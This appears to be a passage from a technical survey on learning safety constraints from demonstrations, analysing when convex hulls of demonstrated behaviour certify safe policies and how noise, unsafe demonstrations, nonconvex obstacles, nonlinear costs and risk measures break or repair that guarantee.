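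If no flight spends more than 10 minutes over either area, Hoeffding's inequality with a 5% failure chance leaves the guaranteed hull empty until each pilot has flown 488 times. An inequality that uses the observed spread of the flights could need fewer. The learner can at least recognize from an empty hull that it has too little data. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides a similar warning for learned constraints. The user picks a confidence level, and the method either returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one, or reports that there are too few trajectories.

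The guaranteed hull also takes a lot of computation when there are many features. If the regions are boxes, the learner can build one hull from all the lower-left corners, another from all the lower-right corners and so on, and intersect them. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ hulls, so checking a single policy takes 32 linear programs with 5 features and about a million with 20. According to Lindner and colleagues, constructing the set explicitly from $k$ demonstrations takes on the order of $k \log k$ steps with up to three features and $k^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ with more. For 100 demonstrations and 10 features, $k^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ is 10 billion.

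Both problems disappear if the learner knows that increasing any feature can only do harm. It can then subtract the margin of error from each estimate and extend the hull downwards, as it could with exact data, and one linear program is enough. The lowered points are very probably below the true ones, and if they are, everything at or below their hull is safe. With a margin of one minute, the drone learner still certifies every route with a total of at most 3 minutes, even though the guaranteed hull is empty.

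### One run per driver

Recordings of human drivers often contain only one trip per person. With a single run, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of up to 18.8 in the example with 20 policies. Since no total can exceed 10, this guarantee gives no information.

Adding drivers can make the problem worse. In the example with lots, a single recorded run has a total of 0 or 10 under each constraint. After ten drivers, the chance that at least one of them recorded a 10 under a given constraint is 99.9%, and the hull then extends to twice the limit. An additional safe demonstration does no harm if its point is exact, but a noisy point may land past the limit and extend the hull with it.

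Lindner and colleagues mention two assumptions, either of which would restore the guarantee. The first is that the environment is deterministic. One run then gives the exact feature expectations of a demonstrator who also acts deterministically. The second is that every recorded run is itself within the limits. The proof then applies directly to the runs' feature totals, so nothing has to be estimated, even if the environment is random. The second assumption is stricter than requiring demonstrators to keep only their expected cost within the limits.

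The learner can also pool drivers. If it averages the runs of 355 drivers, it estimates the feature expectations of a mixture policy that picks one of them at random. Hoeffding's inequality still applies because it does not require the runs to come from the same policy. With 7,100 drivers, this gives 20 points. The learner has to form the groups without looking at how the runs turned out, for example by destination, because averaging a group chosen for its costly runs would overestimate the cost of the mixture policy. Pooling shrinks the hull, since the average of cautious and brisk drivers lies between them, but it also allows a group to include some unsafe drivers, provided that the group's average is within the limits.

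### One unsafe demonstration

Suppose we plot the drone's minutes over houses on the horizontal axis and its minutes over the motorway on the vertical axis. The limit of 5 minutes in total is a straight line from (0, 5) to (5, 0), and the safe policies are below it. The three pilots' points form a triangle whose long side, from (4, 1) to (1, 4), lies on this line.

Now a fourth pilot ignores the rule and flies at (5, 5). The hull expands to include a wedge with its base on the limit and its tip at (5, 5). The learner certifies the whole wedge as safe, but every point beyond its base breaks the limit. The wedge has an area of 7.5, compared with 4.5 for the safe triangle.

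Additional safe demonstrations widen the wedge. If other pilots demonstrate the corners (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5), the hull becomes a square with an area of 25, and half of it is unsafe. A learner that earns reward for minutes over either area will then pick (5, 5), the demonstration from the one pilot who broke the rule. Building the hull by repeatedly adding the furthest demonstration doesn't help, because this method tends to add outliers like that one first.

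The damage from unsafe demonstrations is bounded, because the cost of a policy in the hull is a weighted average of the demonstrators' costs and so never exceeds that of the worst demonstrator. But a large collection is very likely to contain an unsafe demonstration. If each demonstration is safe with probability 99%, independently of the others, the probability that 200 of them are all safe is only 13%.

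### Hulls that tolerate unsafe demonstrations

A person who can recognise an unsafe demonstration but cannot state the safety rule needs to check only the hull's vertices. If all the vertices are safe, so is every other demonstration, because it is a weighted average of them. If one is unsafe, the learner removes it and recomputes the hull, which may expose new vertices to check. In high dimensions this saves little work, because nearly every demonstration is a vertex.

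Without a reviewer, the learner can assume that at most $f$ demonstrations are unsafe and certify only the points that stay in the hull whichever $f$ demonstrations are removed. At least one of these removals leaves only safe demonstrations, so the certified points lie inside the hull of the safe ones. Vaidya and Garg (2013) analysed this set in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, for networks of computers that must agree on a vector although some of them are faulty.

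A slightly weaker assumption is enough, namely that at most $f$ demonstrations break any one limit. Suppose a certified policy broke a limit. If $f$ or fewer demonstrations cost at least as much as this policy, the learner could remove them all. The remaining demonstrations would all cost less than the policy, so no average of them would match it, and it would not have been certified. So more than $f$ demonstrations must cost at least as much as the policy, and they all break the limit too, which contradicts the assumption.

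Vaidya and Garg show that the set always contains at least one point if there are at least $(d+1)f+1$ demonstrations, and that it can be empty with $d+1$ demonstrations and $f = 1$. The drone example illustrates both results. With only three pilots, removing any one of them leaves a side of the triangle, and the three sides have no point in common. With the fourth pilot at (5, 5), the set contains only the point (2.5, 2.5), where the diagonals of the quadrilateral cross. Its total is exactly 5 minutes, so it is safe.

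A learner that tolerates up to $f$ unsafe demonstrations can certify a vertex as safe if and only if at least $f+1$ demonstrators were there. With four equally likely vertices and $f = 1$, the learner needs 18 safe demonstrations for a 95% chance of zero regret on a new task, compared with 11 when it trusts every demonstration. The learner does worse when demonstrators are spread evenly through a square. If it tolerates 5% unsafe demonstrations and these lie far from the best corner, it loses about 16% of the best reward, however many demonstrations it collects.

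Vaidya and Garg's linear program also takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate set of weights for every possible removal of $f$ demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations and $f = 5$, that is about 2.5 billion sets. Faster methods tolerate fewer unsafe demonstrations. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) reports linear-time approximations that work for $f \le \lceil k/2^d \rceil - 1$. In ten dimensions, they can't handle even one unsafe demonstration among 200, whereas Vaidya and Garg's condition guarantees a point for up to 18.

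An easier safeguard is to cap the weight of each demonstration in the linear program, say at 10%. The pilot who exceeds the limit by 5 minutes can then push a certified policy over it by at most half a minute. The cap limits the violation but doesn't remove it, and it also cuts off the corners of the hull.

The learner may instead estimate how likely each demonstrator is to be safe. *Convex Hulls under Uncertainty* (Agarwal, Har-Peled and colleagues, 2014) computes the probability that a point lies in the hull when each input point exists only with some probability. If a point exists when its demonstrator is safe, this probability is a lower bound on the chance that a policy is safe. For three pilots who are each safe with a probability of 95%, the bound is 86% for the policy at (2, 2), which is in the hull only if all three are safe. With two pilots at each corner, it rises to 99.3%. The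 calculation takes about $k \log k$ steps in the plane and $k^d$ in higher dimensions, though random sampling gives an approximation. It also assumes that the demonstrators err independently, which is doubtful for drivers who all speed on the same empty road.

### Learners that weigh the evidence

Methods that fit a constraint to the demonstrations can treat a few violations as noise, but they lose the hull's guarantee. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested four such methods on simulated robots, including a running robot that had to stay on one side of a boundary. Random actions during data collection made 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrated trajectories break the rule. The learned policies broke it more often as the share of violating demonstrations rose. Even the most robust method, which looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations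 most likely, got much worse at 80%. Human violations may be harder to handle than these random ones, because a driver who speeds to save time looks the same as one who is allowed to speed.

Two methods from 2026 still assume that the demonstrations are safe. In one of them, *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) train a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to appear in the demonstrations, and use this estimate as a measure of safety. An unsafe demonstration would mainly make similar states look safe, without certifying everything between it and the other demonstrations. But the method deliberately balances caution against reward, and its theorem, which limits the value of undemonstrated actions, is not guaranteed to hold when the safety estimate is a probability.

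An unsafe demonstration would affect the two versions of Zhang and colleagues' method differently. When they know the form of the constraint, they require every demonstrated state to satisfy it, so one unsafe state can enlarge the estimated safe set, much as it can enlarge a convex hull. When they don't know the form, they train a neural network with a penalty for each demonstrated state that it classifies as unsafe. A few unsafe states among thousands add little to the total penalty, so the network can still classify them as unsafe. It can misclassify safe states for the same reason, so a demonstrated state is not guaranteed to be classified as safe.

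## Nonconvex state constraints: counterexamples and partial remedies

If the true safe set is not convex, the hull can contain unsafe states even when every demonstration is safe and recorded exactly. The simplest cause is an obstacle that the demonstrators drive around.

### Averages that hit an obstacle

Suppose a round pillar of radius 0.5 stands at (0, 0), and two demonstrators drive from (−2, 0) to (2, 0). Each drives in two straight segments, one through (0, 1) and the other through (0, −1). Both stay at least 0.89 from the pillar's centre, so both are safe. Their equally weighted average is the straight line from start to goal, which runs through the pillar's centre. With weight $\lambda$ on the upper path, the averaged path crosses $x = 0$ at height $2\lambda - 1$, and it hits the pillar for every $\lambda$ between ¼ and ¾.

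The hull of the two paths is a rhombus with an area of 4, and the pillar takes up about 20% of it. A single demonstration is enough to cause the problem. The hull of the upper path alone is the triangle between that path and the straight line from start to goal, and this triangle contains half of the pillar. Including the lower path, which is just as safe, adds the other half.

Randomly choosing one of the two paths at the start avoids the pillar, as it did the parked truck, but it never produces a new route.

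### Averages that no car can drive

Averaging can also fail when there are no obstacles. Chou and colleagues test their method on a Dubins car, a vehicle model that always moves at speed 1 and can only steer. Suppose two such cars leave the same point with headings of +60° and −60°. Both move forward at 0.5, while moving sideways at 0.87 in opposite directions. The average of their positions therefore moves straight ahead at 0.5, which a Dubins car cannot do.

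After two seconds the average position is (1, 0). A car that follows the average heading has reached (2, 0) by then, outside the hull of the positions that the two demonstrators visited. The car can drive along the averaged line, but it reaches every point in half the time. Arriving early is harmless if the limits concern only position, but at a crossing the car might meet traffic that the demonstrators avoided through their timing.

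With linear dynamics, the average of two possible motions is also possible. This can fail for the Dubins car, because its velocity $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ is not linear in the heading $\theta$. Headings also wrap around. Two cars with headings of 170° and −170° drive in almost the same direction, but the average of the two numbers is 0°, which is nearly the opposite direction. Using the cosine and sine of the heading instead removes the jump, but the average of two different points on a circle lies inside the circle, so it is not a heading.

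These failures are less dangerous than the one in the pillar example. If the safe set is convex, a learner can search for a path that the car can drive and whose states all lie in the hull. Any such path is safe, though one may not exist.

### Why safe data cannot confirm convexity

The learner cannot determine from more safe demonstrations whether its hull contains a pillar. It has finitely many recorded states, so any unvisited state in the hull has a small ball around it that contains none of them. The demonstrations would be safe whether that ball were an obstacle or free space. Only demonstrations that visited the whole hull would settle the question, and the hull would then add no states to those already known to be safe.

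If even one unsafe state lies inside the hull, the safe set is not convex, since by the hull theorem a convex safe set would contain that state. A learner with a map or an accident report can check for this by running the earlier linear program on each known unsafe state to see whether that state is a weighted average of demonstrated states. The test doesn't show which other parts of the hull are unsafe.

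A detour can also show that the safe set isn't convex. Suppose the learner knows that the demonstrator wanted the shortest path and could have driven straight. If the demonstrator who drove through (0, 1) was optimal, the inference rule of Chou and colleagues implies that some state on the straight line is unsafe. Both ends of the line are safe, so the safe set can't be convex.

If an expert or a simulator can tell whether a given state is safe, the learner can have randomly chosen states from the hull checked. With fourteen checks, the learner has a 95% chance of finding the pillar. If the pillar's radius were a tenth as large, this would take about 1,500 checks. If many checks find only safe states, any unsafe region in the hull is probably small, but the learner can't rule one out.

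The number of obstacles raises the same difficulty. In their work on parametric constraints, Chou and colleagues describe the unsafe set as a union of simple shapes, such as boxes, and add a box only when the data can't be explained without it. They note that data alone can't give a reliable upper limit on the number of boxes, because the demonstrations may never reach some part of the constraint. If a learner allows only one box and has found one obstacle, it would treat everything else as free, including any second obstacle.

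They tested this on a U-shaped obstacle made of three boxes. After two demonstrations, the learner used two boxes, which also covered some free space. The third demonstration forced it to add a box, and the error vanished. They also tried a diagonal obstacle that no finite number of boxes fits exactly. With one, two, three and four demonstrations, the learner needed 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes, respectively. Allowing more boxes than necessary keeps the guarantee but can reduce the number of certified states.

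### Balls around safe states

Without convexity, the learner needs some other assumption to certify states that nobody has visited. One option is a limit on how quickly safety can change. Let $h(x)$ be the safety margin at state $x$, so that $x$ is safe if $h(x) \ge 0$. Suppose the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. For any demonstrated state $x_i$,

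$$h(x) \ge h(x_i) - L\,\|x - x_i\|,$$

so every state within a distance of $h(x_i)/L$ is safe. The union of these balls is safe whatever the shape of the safe set.

For the pillar, the margin is the distance to its surface, and $L = 1$. The state (0, 1) has a margin of 0.5, so its ball just touches the pillar. The balls around the states on the two paths together cover all the free space between the paths and the pillar.

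Averaging two states is safe if $h(x_1) + h(x_2) \ge L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$, because the two balls then cover the whole segment between the states. The states (0, 1) and (0, −1) fail this test, since their margins add up to 1 and they are 2 apart. The states (0, 1) and (0, 1.6), on the same side of the pillar, pass easily.

The learner has to know both the slope limit and the margins. A safe demonstration shows only that the margin isn't negative, so without a measurement, such as a distance-sensor reading, every ball has a radius of zero. If the learner underestimates the slope limit, the balls can include unsafe states. With $L = ½$, for example, the ball around (0, 1) would have a radius of 1 and reach the pillar's centre. Chou and colleagues list the assumption of Lipschitz continuity among the drawbacks of methods that learn safety by exploring, some of which can still visit unsafe states.

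In high dimensions, each certified ball may cover only a small fraction of the safe region. If the region is itself ball-shaped, a ball with half its radius has $2^{-d}$ of its volume in $d$ dimensions, so covering the region in ten dimensions takes at least 1,024 such balls.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020) applies a related idea to dynamical systems. It uses an expert's states and inputs to learn a control barrier function, which marks a set of states in which a controller can keep the system. The guarantee holds only if the region around the expert's states lies inside the safe set and the states are close enough together.

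### Separate hulls for separate regions

A nonconvex safe set may be convex within some regions. If the learner knows such a region, the hull theorem applies there, so the hull of the demonstrated states in that region is safe. Repeating this for several regions gives a union of safe hulls.

Suppose someone tells the learner that the safe states are convex within each of four regions around the pillar: left of $x = -0.5$, right of $x = 0.5$, above $y = 0.5$ and below $y = -0.5$. The learner builds one hull in each region from the states on the two paths. Together, the four hulls cover the rhombus except the square around the pillar. Their union has an area of 3, which is 93% of the free space in the rhombus.

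The learner must not average states from different hulls, because a union of convex sets need not be convex. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) applies the idea of a convex safe set to feature expectations, but it describes the learned set as a union of hyper-rectangles and wrongly concludes that the union is convex. For example, the L-shaped union of a rectangle from (0, 0) to (3, 1) and another from (0, 0) to (1, 3) contains (3, 0) and (0, 3) but not their midpoint (1.5, 1.5).

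A further problem is that a rectangle around several demonstrations can extend beyond their hull. In the drone example, any axis-aligned rectangle containing the three pilots' points, (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 1), also contains (4, 4), which is 3 minutes over the limit.

A system that moves in steps can also cross the unsafe set when it changes hulls. Suppose a robot steps from (−0.6, 0), in the left hull, to (0, 0.6), in the upper hull. Both states are safe, but the straight line between them goes through the pillar, passing 0.42 from its centre. To prevent this, both ends of each step must lie in the same hull, so the robot can change hulls only at a state that belongs to both. In some experiments by Chou and colleagues, the straight lines between consecutive states of a demonstration cut through the unsafe set because the constraint applied only to the states.

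The regions must come from a map or some other source of knowledge. Grouping the demonstrations into an upper and a lower cluster is not enough, because a small pillar could stand in the middle of either cluster. A later section covers racing controllers that use hulls of nearby states, where the same question arises.

### When the unsafe set is convex

A pillar is itself convex, and the learner can use this to certify states outside the hull. Suppose that the unsafe set as a whole is convex and that the learner knows one unsafe state $u$. A state $x$ is then safe if some demonstrated state $s$ lies on the segment between $u$ and $x$:

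1. Suppose that $x$ is unsafe.
2. The unsafe set is convex and contains both $u$ and $x$, so it contains the whole segment between them, including $s$.
3. But $s$ is safe, so $x$ must be safe too.

Chou and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the unsafe set is an interval. Suppose the demonstrations visit 2 and 7 on a line, and the demonstrator avoided a trajectory through 4 and 5 that has a better objective value. At least one of 4 and 5 must be unsafe, though the learner doesn't know which. If a state below 2 were also unsafe, the interval would contain 2, which is safe because a demonstration visited it. The same argument applies to states above 7, so all states up to 2 and from 7 onwards are safe.

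In the plane, the learner certifies every state that lies behind a demonstrated path as seen from the unsafe state. If it knows that (0, 0) is unsafe, it can use the two paths around the pillar to certify everything outside the rhombus, however far away. If it knows no unsafe state, it can infer from the detour that some state on the straight line is unsafe, because the demonstrators wanted the shortest path and could have driven straight. Whichever state that is, one of the two paths lies between it and any state outside the rhombus, so the learner certifies the same region.

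Chou and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about the obstacle's shape, a learner can use such detours to identify as unsafe only states within one step's length of the obstacle's edge. Any trajectory that goes deeper also has a state in that outer layer, and that state alone could explain why the demonstrator avoided the trajectory. This limit doesn't matter for the certificate, since one unsafe state anywhere in the set is enough.

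The three remedies certify different parts of the free space around the pillar:

| What the learner knows | Free space between the paths and the pillar | Free space outside the paths |
|---|---|---|
| A slope limit, and the margin at each demonstrated state | all | a band along the paths |
| Four regions in which the safe set is convex | 93% | none |
| The unsafe set is convex, and (0, 0) is unsafe | none | all |

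A learner given the facts in the last two rows can certify as safe everything except the pillar and the four corners of the square around it.

The proof assumes that the set of all unsafe states is convex, so it fails when there is a second obstacle. If another pillar stands at (0, 3), the safe state (0, 1) lies between (0, 0) and (0, 3), but (0, 3) is unsafe. The argument can be repaired if the learner knows that there are at most $N$ convex obstacles. Among any $N+1$ states with a demonstrated safe state between every two of them, at least one must be safe. Otherwise, two of them would be in the same obstacle, which would then also contain the safe state between them.

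With two pillars, suppose the learner knows that (0, 0) and (0, 3) are unsafe. They belong to different pillars because the safe state (0, 1) lies between them. The state (0, −2) must then be safe, since the safe state (0, −1) separates it from both. As before, the learner can't infer $N$ from safe demonstrations alone.

### How recent methods represent nonconvex sets

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, describe the unsafe set as a union of polytopes. Enough polytopes can represent any shape, but using many may make the method slow. The demonstrations need only be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. As in their earlier parametric method, they certify a state as safe only if it is safe under every parameter value that fits the data.

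Methods from 2025 and 2026 often relax this requirement or take the constraint as given. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) generates random inputs, labels as unsafe those that would have had a lower objective value than the demonstration, and describes the unsafe area by a logical combination of convex inequalities. Its solver looks for one set of parameters that fits the data, but other sets may fit equally well, and a state that is safe under the chosen set could be unsafe under another.

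*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* mostly learns keep-out distances, which make the unsafe region a ball around an object. In a simulated driving task, the learned distance was off by about 1 centimetre, and all 1,000 test plans avoided the obstacle. In a simulated task with two robot arms, 92 of 100 plans moved a rope past an obstacle. The method also fitted a peanut-shaped region to two round obstacles from a single demonstration. The false-positive and false-negative rates were 1.11% and 0.20%, so it classified some unsafe positions as safe. A theorem in the paper bounds the error in the learned distances, assuming that the form of the constraint is known and that measurement errors don't change which limits the demonstrator had reached. A planner can add the bound to the learned distance as a safety margin.

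Two other methods aim for a high probability of safety instead of certainty. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* uses a Gaussian process that can represent obstacles of many shapes. It picks a start or goal for the next demonstration only if the Gaussian process gives that state at least a chosen probability of being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) builds nonconvex safe sets by cutting obstacles out of convex regions. The user supplies the regions and the obstacles, so the learner has to learn only the system's dynamics.

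*ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) enforces limits at every step of a robot's motion. The robot models it uses generate a short sequence of actions by repeatedly refining random noise. If a refinement would cross a limit, ActSafeGuard shortens it so that it ends on the boundary. A sequence that starts within the limits therefore stays within them. In simulation, every executed step met the limits. Without the safeguard, two models met the position limits in only 51% and 23% of steps, even though all their training demonstrations had met them.

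The guarantee depends on the limits being accurate. In the simulations, Ma and colleagues took the smallest and largest value of each joint angle in the demonstrations and tightened them where they exceeded the manufacturer's range. The resulting box contains the hull of the demonstrated joint positions, but also combinations of angles that no demonstration came near. A constraint on several joints at once, such as one that keeps the two arms from colliding, could rule out some of these combinations.

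Ma and colleagues tested the method on a real robot, which had to guide a ball along a track without leaving an L-shaped, and therefore nonconvex, corridor. The robot succeeded in all five trials, compared with four of five without the safeguard. The method works in such a corridor because it only needs to find where the straight line from the current point first meets the boundary. But they specified the corridor themselves and leave learning such constraints automatically to future work.

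## Nonlinear features and risk limits: counterexamples and partial remedies

A mixture policy built from the demonstrations meets every expected-cost limit that the demonstrators meet, because its expected cost is a weighted average of theirs. The cost can be any function of states and actions, and the learner doesn't need a list of features.

The features matter when the learner extends the guarantee from a mixture to other policies with the same feature expectations. The proof allows this extension because it assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of the features. If some cost is not, the hull can contain very unsafe policies.

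### Equal feature expectations, different costs

Suppose a controller sets the temperature of an incubator at every step. The only feature, $x$, is the number of degrees above the target. The hidden cost is $x^2$, which must average at most 1 per step. One demonstrator keeps the incubator at −1 and another at +1, so each has an average cost of 1. The hull is the interval from −1 to 1. A policy that alternates between −10 and +10 has a mean of 0, in the middle of the hull, but its average cost is 100. A coin-flip mixture of the two demonstrators also has a mean of 0, but its average cost is 1.

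The certificate is valid for every possible set of demonstrations and every limit exactly when policies with equal feature expectations always have equal expected costs. If they do, a policy in the hull has the same expected cost as the mixture of demonstrated policies with the same weights, and that mixture is safe. If they don't, there are two policies with the same feature expectations and different expected costs, say 3 and 7. If the limit is 3 and the only demonstrator follows the first policy, the hull is a single point that both policies share, so the learner certifies the second policy even though its expected cost is above the limit.

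If the cost is nearly linear in the features, a policy in the hull can exceed the limit only slightly. Suppose a weighted sum of the features plus a constant is within $\varepsilon$ of the true cost at every step. Two policies with equal feature expectations have the same expected weighted sum, so their expected costs differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ per step. A policy in the hull therefore exceeds the limit by at most $2\varepsilon$ per step. If the incubator can deviate by up to 10 degrees, the cost lies between 0 and 100. The constant 50 is always within 50 of it, so the excess is at most 100, and the alternating policy exceeds the limit by 99. If the incubator can deviate by only 2 degrees, the bound is 4 and the worst excess is 3. Every policy in the hull is safe if the demonstrators are known to stay at least $2\varepsilon$ per step below every limit.

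### Features left off the list

The incubator example fails because the learner lacks the feature $x^2$, in which the cost is linear. In the drone example, three pilots had expected minutes over houses and motorway of (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 1). Suppose they all fly by day and the rules also allow at most one expected minute of night flying. A policy with expected minutes of (2, 2), all at night, breaks the night limit by 3 minutes, but it lies in the hull if the learner doesn't record the time of day. If the learner also records night minutes, the pilots' points become (4, 1, 0), (1, 4, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the night policy's point, (2, 2, 4), is outside the hull. Without that feature, more daytime demonstrations would make the problem worse by enlarging the hull, so that more night flights would be certified as safe.

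Yet leaving features out also makes the hull useful, as when the learner ignored which way drivers turn and could certify driving straight ahead. This is safe if the limits don't depend on the turn, just as ignoring the time of day would be safe if the limits didn't depend on it. The learner can't determine from safe demonstrations whether the limits depend on an omitted feature, because the demonstrations contain no information about the cost of other policies. If a policy in the hull breaks a limit even though all the demonstrations were safe, then a feature is missing or the limit isn't of the assumed kind.

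The feature assumption often helps the learner less than it seems to. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the recorded features, it is highest at a vertex of the hull. Every vertex is a demonstration, so the learner could replay that demonstrator's policy. Lindner and colleagues likewise note that, for linear rewards and constraints, choosing the best demonstrated policy gives the same result as their method. In an unchanged environment, a policy in the hull can beat every demonstrator only if the reward depends on something the features omit, such as the destination. The assumption also helps when the dynamics change, since a demonstrated policy may then no longer be safe.

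### Adding features until the cost is linear

Adding a feature never makes the certificate less safe. Any weights on the demonstrations that reproduce a policy's feature expectations on the longer list also reproduce them on the shorter one, so the longer list certifies a subset of the same policies. An unnecessary feature may therefore mean that fewer policies are certified, whereas the guarantee can fail if a needed feature is missing.

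If the learner adds $x^2$ as a second feature in the incubator example, the demonstrations become (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The alternating policy, at (0, 100), is now outside the hull. The policy that stays exactly on target, at (0, 0), is also outside, although it is the safest. A third demonstrator who stays on target turns the hull into a triangle that covers 75% of the true safe set, provided the controller can hold any temperature. Alternatively, if the learner knows that a larger $x^2$ can only do harm, it can extend the hull downwards and certify (0, 0) without a third demonstration.

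The same two features work if the demonstrators were aiming at a different temperature $a$, since $(x-a)^2 = x^2 - 2ax + a^2$ is still a weighted sum of $x$ and $x^2$ plus a constant. More variables require more features. With ten state variables, there are 65 features if we include all squares and pairwise products, and 1,000 if we include all products of up to four factors. With 1,000 features, the hull has no volume until there are 1,001 demonstrations, and it needs far more to cover much of the safe set.

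A learner that doesn't know the form of the cost could divide the temperature scale into bins 0.1 degrees wide and record the time spent in each. With demonstrations only at −1 and +1, a certified policy must stay in the two bins centred there, so its cost is at most $1.05^2$, or about 1.10. But the learner again fails to certify the policy that stays on target, because no demonstrator visited the bin containing the target.

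With finitely many states and actions, the learner needs no features beyond the occupancy measure, since every expected cost is linear in it. But every policy in the hull then has the same occupancies as some mixture of the demonstrators, and therefore the same expected cost and reward. So the best policy in the hull is no better than the best demonstrator, and the learner gains nothing over mixing the demonstrators, which requires no features. The occupancy measure also omits any variable missing from the recorded state, such as the time of day.

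### Limits on expectations that mixing breaks

Choosing a pilot at random also fails for some limits. Suppose the drone's rules cap the product of the two expected times, $f_1 f_2 \le 4$. The pilots at (4, 1) and (1, 4) are both at the limit. A fair coin flip between them gives expected times of (2.5, 2.5) minutes, whose product is 6.25. If the first pilot is chosen with probability $\lambda$, the product is $4 + 9\lambda(1-\lambda)$, so every mixture that uses both pilots exceeds the limit.

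A limit on the expected product of the two times in a single flight sounds similar but causes no difficulty, because a mixture averages this expected value. If each pilot's times don't vary between flights, the product is 4 on every flight, so the mixture's expected product is also 4.

The hull can also be safe under a constraint that only looks nonlinear. For positive distances, a limit on expected collisions per expected kilometre, $f_1/f_2 \le r$, is equivalent to the linear constraint $f_1 - r f_2 \le 0$.

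### Limits on risk

Some rules restrict how much the total cost varies between runs, or how bad the worst runs can be. Call the total cost of a run its loss. The simplest such rule is a limit on the variance of the loss. As two of the drone pilots showed earlier, a lottery between two policies can have a positive variance even if neither policy's loss ever varies. With weight $\lambda$ on the first of two policies with expected losses $m_1$ and $m_2$,

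$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Var}_2 + \lambda(1-\lambda)(m_1 - m_2)^2.$$

The last term is the variance that the lottery adds. It is at most a quarter of the squared difference between the policies' expected losses, so mixing policies with similar expected losses adds little variance.

Conditional value at risk is the mean loss in the worst runs, here the worst 5%. A policy that always loses 1 scores 1. A risky policy that loses 2 with probability 2.5%, and otherwise nothing, also scores 1, because half of its worst 5% of runs lose 2 and the rest lose nothing. Choosing between the two policies with equal probability for each run raises the score to 1.25. Only 1.25% of runs then lose 2, but the rest of the worst 5% lose 1 instead of nothing. Choosing the risky policy in 38 of every 39 runs raises the score to about 1.49.

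If losses are never negative, no mixture can exceed twice the limit $\xi$:

1. The mixture's worst 5% of runs contain some share $a_i$ of each demonstrator's runs, and the weighted average of these shares is 5%.
2. If $a_i$ is at most 5%, those runs contribute no more than the demonstrator's own worst 5% would, which is at most $0.05\,\xi$.
3. If $a_i$ is larger, the mean loss in those runs is still at most $\xi$, so they contribute at most $a_i\,\xi$.
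4. In both cases, the contribution is at most $(a_i + 0.05)\,\xi$. This averages to $0.1\,\xi$, and dividing by 5% gives $2\xi$.

The factor of two is nearly tight. If one policy always loses 1 and another has a 0.005% chance of losing 1,000, a mixture that picks the second policy 95% of the time scores about 1.95.

Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, explain why a risk measure that rewards diversification can penalise a lottery. Averaging two losses lets one offset the other, while choosing between them at random adds a new source of risk. For example, a delivery firm with two policies can average their losses by sending half of each day's parcels under each policy, or it can toss a coin each morning and use one policy for all of that day's parcels.

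| Measure | The two policies | Each alone | Half the parcels each | One policy by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | always lose 0; always lose 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | always lose 1; lose 2 with probability 2.5% | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Probability of a loss | each loses with probability 4%, independently | 4% | 7.84% | 4% |

The two authors prove that, among a broad class of convex risk measures, only the expected loss is also convex in the distribution, meaning that a lottery's risk never exceeds the weighted average of the risks of the distributions it mixes. The core of the proof treats a loss with finitely many possible values as a lottery over fixed losses. If the measure is convex in the distribution, the loss's risk is at most the weighted average of those fixed losses, which is its expected loss. But measures in this class never rate an uncertain loss as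 less risky than a fixed loss with the same mean, so the risk must equal the expected loss.

They also show that the mean plus a multiple of the variance, conditional value at risk, and the entropic risk measure $\gamma \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{L/\gamma}]$, where $L$ is the loss and $\gamma$ here is a positive constant, are concave in the distribution. A lottery's risk is then at least the weighted average of the risks of the distributions it mixes. The same holds, again under a technical continuity condition, for every convex risk measure that makes the risk of a sum equal the sum of the risks when the losses always rise and fall together. They construct counterexamples showing that it doesn't hold for all convex risk measures.

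Concavity doesn't determine whether mixing preserves a risk limit, however. The entropic risk is at most $\xi$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}[e^{L/\gamma}] \le e^{\xi/\gamma}$. This limits an expected value, so if several policies meet the limit, every mixture of them does too. A safety learner needs only the set of loss distributions within the limit to be convex. Acciaio and Svindland note that value at risk has this property. At the 5% level, value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most 5%, so a limit on it is a limit on the probability of a violation. Like the collision probability earlier, the probability of a violation is an expected value, so a mixture averages it. In the example with losses of 1 and 2, the probabilities of losing more than 1 are 0% and 2.5%, and the even mixture has 1.25%.

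A limit on value at risk ignores how large the rare losses are. A 4% chance of losing a million has a 5% value at risk of zero, while a certain loss of 1 has a value at risk of 1. Conditional value at risk accounts for the size of rare losses, but a mixture of policies that each meet a limit on it can still exceed that limit.

Few risk measures keep their value when policies with equal risk are mixed. *Large deviations for risk measures in finite mixture models* (2017) lists the mean, quantiles and convex shortfall risk measures as having a closely related property, which conditional value at risk has only under extra requirements. A shortfall risk measure is the smallest amount $m$ for which the expected value of some increasing function of $L - m$ stays below a threshold, so a limit on it is also a limit on an expected value. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (2014) shows that the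 convex risk measures that keep their value under such mixing are a generalised class of shortfall measures. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) finds only four kinds that do so in another family, based on Choquet expected utility. Safety learning can use a somewhat wider range of measures, because the mixture's risk only has to stay within the limit, not equal that of its parts. For example, mixing policies that all meet several shortfall limits gives a policy that meets them too.

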